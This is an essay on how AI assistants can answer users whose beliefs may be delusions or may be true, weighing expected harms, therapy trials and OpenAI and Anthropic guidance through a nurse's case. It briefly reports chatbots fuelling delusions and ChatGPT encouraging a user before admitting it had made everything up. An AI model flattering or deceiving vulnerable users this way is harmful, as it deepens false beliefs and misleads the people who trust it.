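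The model also assumes that examining the belief continues to do little harm, which is true only if the examination makes progress toward an answer. An assistant that spends fifty messages exploring the signals with the man is keeping him occupied with them.

Imminent danger affects the choice more than any of this. Suppose the man says he is going next door with a hammer. An attack would do 100 units of harm, and it is 20% likely if the assistant only discusses the signals but 5% likely if it tries to keep him at home. Trying to keep him at home therefore reduces the expected harm by 15 units, whatever the value of p. No mistake about the signals does more than 10 units of harm, so the assistant should try to keep him at home before it discusses them.

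Danger can also be a reason to act on a claim sooner. If a woman writes that her former partner is at her door, wrongly dismissing her might do 60 units of harm, and asking her questions while he forces the lock might do 21. If the other harms stay the same, the assistant should act as though she is right once p passes 0.3. It can do that by telling her to ring the police, without claiming to know who is outside.

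### Neither agreeing nor confronting

Clinicians who treat delusions would dispute the model's assumption that dismissing a false belief does no harm. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told the Guardian that if you immediately tell people they are completely wrong, they will most likely "withdraw from you and become more socially isolated", according to the extract in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. If that withdrawal carries a penalty of even 2 units, the expected penalty for dismissing is 2(1 − p) + 6p, or 2 + 4p. This is more than 1 + p, the expected penalty for another reply, at every value of p. A blunt dismissal is then never the best reply, even when the assistant is certain that the belief is false.

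Morrin was speaking from clinical experience and gave no figure for how often people withdraw. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model argued directly with conspiracy believers and changed many of their minds, which is some evidence to the contrary. But those believers had signed up for a study and weren't psychiatric patients. A user who withdraws from an assistant can also quickly find a more agreeable chatbot.

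Cognitive therapy for psychosis is the best-developed alternative to confrontation. Without pretending to share the patient's belief, the therapist starts by asking what happened, and separates what the patient noticed from what they concluded. The patient says how sure they are, often as a percentage. The two then list other possible explanations and design a test, agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean.

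The man who believes his neighbours' equipment is sending signals through his bedroom wall might agree to spend two nights at his sister's house, ten miles away, and rate the signals' strength each evening. Before he leaves, he has to say what he would conclude from each result, because otherwise he may decide afterwards that the neighbours followed him. If the signals are just as strong at his sister's, the neighbours' equipment is a poor explanation. If they stop, something about the flat is involved, and his landlord could test whether it is the heat pump by switching it off for an hour without telling him which hour. He may still decide that the neighbours followed him. A therapist would notice and change course, but an assistant might not hear from him again.

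The trial evidence for this kind of therapy is mixed. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled the trials in 2014 and found that the therapy reduced hallucinations and delusions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In trials whose assessors did not know which treatment a patient had received, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in the others. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from assessors who hoped the therapy would work.

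More recent therapies aimed specifically at persecutory delusions have done better. In the Feeling Safe trial, which Daniel Freeman and colleagues published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions received six months of either the Feeling Safe Programme or befriending, which is friendly conversation without therapy. At the end, patients' conviction in their delusion, on a scale from 0 to 100%, was 10.7 points lower with Feeling Safe than with befriending (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). Since both groups had somebody to talk to, company alone doesn't explain the difference. The trial was small, though, and the interval includes differences as small as 1.6 points.

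In Feeling Safe, therapists spend little time disputing what happened in the past. Patients choose to work on problems that keep the fear going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence, and then return to places they have been avoiding to learn that they are safe there now. An earlier trial by Freeman's group, from 2015, treated only worry. Among 150 patients with persecutory delusions, six sessions lowered scores on a 24-point delusion scale by 2.1 points more than standard care did. By contrast, in Philippa Garety and colleagues' SlowMo trial, about 360 patients took part, and teaching people to slow down and consider other explanations made no significant difference to paranoia at 24 weeks on the main measure (p = 0.06).

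An assistant can't simply copy these therapies. Clinicians had already judged that the patients in the trials were deluded, so the results show how to weaken a false belief, not how to tell whether a belief is false. Returning to a feared street without precautions is good for a patient whom nobody is following, but it would be dangerous for the nurse if someone is following her. The assistant can more safely borrow the open questions and the help with sleep, because they do no harm if she is right.

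People who have had psychosis could also give an assistant instructions while they are well. Morrin's paper proposes such "digital advance statements", according to the abstract quoted on Slashdot. For example, a man with bipolar disorder could write that if he begins describing a world-changing invention at four in the morning, the assistant should remind him to ring his sister. This would give the assistant evidence from before the present episode, which it normally lacks, but it should still look at the invention itself.

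### Is "it is real to you" evasive?

People who want to avoid both agreement and confrontation often say something like "I understand that this is real to you". If a user has asked whether someone is following them, this reply addresses their feelings but doesn't answer the question. A user with a delusion may also take it for agreement, and one who is right will probably find it patronising.

The objection is correct about the phrase, but an assistant can decline to give a verdict without being evasive. It could say, "I can't tell from here whether the car is following you, but it would help to know whether it is parked on your street in the morning." This admits what the assistant doesn't know and gives the nurse a way to find out.

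Sometimes the assistant knows the truth, or nearly does. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the neighbours have a transmitter and answers "we can't be sure", it misleads the man. OpenAI (2025) forbids this fairly clearly in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The models may not tell even white lies to make someone feel better, and by default they may not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

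This is compatible with Morrin's warning, because he objected to telling people immediately that they are completely wrong. An assistant can ask the man what he has noticed, then say that it thinks a transmitter is very unlikely and explain why. If he asks for its opinion in his first message, the assistant should give it in its first reply.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec on October 27, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In one example, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model suggests that the link could be coincidence and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. This question is good because people tend to remember the matches and forget the misses. The model would violate the guidance by answering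 that the claim "makes perfect sense".

In another version, the user is becoming stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them. Here OpenAI counts the question about misses as a flawed reply because it ignores the distress. The preferred reply suggests a clinician or a trusted person and gives a crisis number, but it doesn't explore the belief. That seems right when the belief is that newscasters are reading the user's thoughts. But a model that responded to the nurse the same way would refer her to a clinician without asking about the deaths. The example doesn't rule out a reply that offers support and also asks about the belief.

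Under this guidance, the model should avoid affirming "ungrounded" beliefs. "Ungrounded" is a better word than "false" because a model can often tell whether someone has given grounds for a claim, even when it can't tell whether the claim is true. The nurse's comparison of records is one such ground. However, thought-reading is an easy case, and a model learns little from it about claims that are physically possible.

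OpenAI's sample reply about aircraft is more careful, because it rules out thought insertion but leaves open what the user saw. It then offers exercises to calm the panic, such as naming five things the user can see, and recommends talking to a professional or a friend. It does not suggest a way to identify the aircraft, but that can wait when someone is writing "help me help me". A calmer user could check a public flight-tracking map, although some military aircraft don't appear on these maps, and not finding an aircraft there might frighten the user more.

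OpenAI reports that an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies as compliant with OpenAI's own standards, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In a technical report on the same update, OpenAI says a related test checks that the model produces no disallowed content when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A model could wrongly persuade the nurse that her claim is false and still pass that test.

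OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and on October 29 it reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Two of these values are relevant to the nurse's case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as being truthful about the model's uncertainty and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what a person wants.

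In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The newscasters of 2025 have the same weakness.

Anthropic relies more on general rules than on examples. In its instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, it acknowledges that Claude can't verify a user's account and forbids it to diagnose anyone or name, even in passing, a condition the user hasn't mentioned. If Claude notices signs of psychosis or mania that the person seems unaware of, it should avoid reinforcing the related beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest a professional or someone the person trusts. The instructions still include a sentence, added in November 2025, stating that "Reasonable disagreements"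 with Claude are not detachment from reality.

Claude has to notice signs of psychosis but avoid making claims about anyone's mental state. It can do both by describing what the person has reported. For example, it can express concern by saying "You have slept four hours since Sunday, and I'm worried about that" without offering a diagnosis such as "you seem manic."

When Claude raises such concerns, Anthropic wants it to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior", presumably to keep the reply kind and short. This rule could do harm. Allan Brooks's episode ended when ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up, and a user whom Claude has been encouraging for a week may also need to hear that the encouragement was a mistake, which one sentence would be enough to say.

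### A reply to the nurse

A therapist would separate what the nurse noticed from what she concluded. She noticed a gap between two sets of figures and saw a grey car on three evenings, and she concluded that the hospital is hiding deaths and that the car is following her. An assistant can accept for now that she saw these things while leaving both conclusions open.

The next step is to find evidence that would look different under different explanations.

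| What she could find out | If her suspicion is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are the missing patients in the table of deaths after transfer? | No, or only some of them | Probably all of them |
| Is it the same number plate each evening? | Probably, unless several people take turns | Quite possibly, if a neighbour works the same hours |
| Is the car parked on her street in the morning? | Rarely | Often, if the driver lives there |
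| Does it appear when she leaves work two hours late? | Often | Rarely |

The number plate is weak evidence by itself, since a neighbour's car would also have the same plate every evening. When and where the car appears is more informative. If a car belonging to a neighbour or another commuter would be on her street in the morning 80% of the time, and a follower's car 5% of the time, seeing it there would lower a 9% probability that someone is following her to about 0.6%. If instead the car appears behind her when she leaves two hours late, and this is 30 times as likely if someone is following her, the same 9% would rise to about 75%. Either observation would be far more informative than a longer discussion of whether hospitals do such things.

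The assistant could reply:

> I can't tell whether your hospital is leaving out deaths, or whether the car is following you. These are separate questions, and the figures are easier to check. Did you compare the deaths patient by patient, or only the totals? Some hospitals list people who die after a transfer in a different table. If the missing patients are there, that probably explains the gap. If they aren't, the regulator should know, and I can look for the right one if you tell me which country you're in. I'd ask you not to send me patients' names or take their records home. A lawyer or a whistleblowing charity can tell you what you are allowed to keep. The car may belong to someone who lives near you and finishes work when you do. But employers do sometimes put pressure on people who raise concerns, so I wouldn't ignore it. When you get home, it would help to write down the time, the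 place and the number plate if you saw it, and to check in the morning whether the car is on your street. It's safer not to follow it or confront the driver. If it stops when you stop, or somebody approaches you, the safest thing is to go somewhere busy and call the police. Is there anyone outside work you could tell about this? And how have you been sleeping since it started?

Most of these steps help whether or not she is right. Dated notes will be useful to a regulator, and if she has misread the table, they will show where. Notes made at the time are also harder for a hospital to dismiss than what she remembers six months later. They should record what she saw separately from what she thinks it means.

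A lawyer can keep her from breaking patient confidentiality, which could get her fired even if every figure is correct. The lawyer or the regulator can also ask the hospital for its own documents.

The friend can be a second witness if they see the car and, because they know her, will notice if she has changed. Nicholls and colleagues mention social isolation, disrupted sleep, stimulant use and existing psychotic or mood disorders among the circumstances in which people have developed delusions involving AI. The friend should come from outside the hospital, since a colleague may be part of the dispute.

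Better sleep helps whether the user's belief is true or false. In a 2017 trial by Freeman and colleagues, 3,755 British students with insomnia received either an online sleep therapy or no extra help. After ten weeks, the therapy had greatly reduced insomnia and slightly reduced paranoia (by about a fifth of a standard deviation). A nurse who sleeps better will also make fewer mistakes when she reads a table of deaths, and she will be a better witness if she has found a real cover-up.

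Writing down every sighting of the car is the one step that could do harm. Police forces and charities commonly advise stalking victims to keep such a record, but someone with a persecutory delusion may start watching for grey cars all day and, because they are common, see many of them. The assistant therefore asks her to make a note when she gets home rather than watch constantly. After two weeks, she and either the assistant or, preferably, her friend should look at the notes and decide whether to continue.

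Her answers should change what the assistant says. If she finds all the missing patients in the table of transfers, the assistant should tell her that this explains the gap, and not look for a new reason to suspect the hospital. If the names aren't there, it should tell her that her case is stronger. If she refuses to look at the table because she thinks the hospital must have forged it, the assistant can ask what evidence from outside the hospital she would trust.

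### When to stop asking questions

Some replies from the nurse would need a faster response than this. If she writes that the car has pulled up behind her and a man is getting out, she needs the police. If she thinks a patient will get the wrong dose tonight, she should ring the senior clinician on duty now and leave the published figures until the morning. The assistant doesn't need to believe either report to give this advice, because a mistaken call would take up only a few minutes of someone's time.

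She might also become a danger to herself or others. Suppose she writes at three in the morning that she has not slept for two nights, that everything is now clear, and that she wants the medical director's home address. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a similar example, in which a user who has been awake for two nights asks for the next day's flights to Iceland to "connect the final dots". The approved reply doesn't list flights and suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one. The nurse's request is more worrying because it involves another person's home. The assistant should refuse to find the address even if she is right about every death, and should urge her to get medical help that day and have someone with her until then.

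The assistant shouldn't take over every decision that she might regret. If she wants to email her accusation to the whole hospital, it can point out that reporting it to a regulator would be safer and that she may feel differently after a night's sleep. According to Mowshowitz, the newest Model Spec gives an angry email as an example of such a decision, and under its rules the model should help the person reflect but not treat its own prediction that they will regret it as their decision. If she still wants to send the email in the morning, the assistant should leave that choice to her.

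Once she is safe and has slept, the missing deaths will still need an explanation, and the assistant should go back to them.
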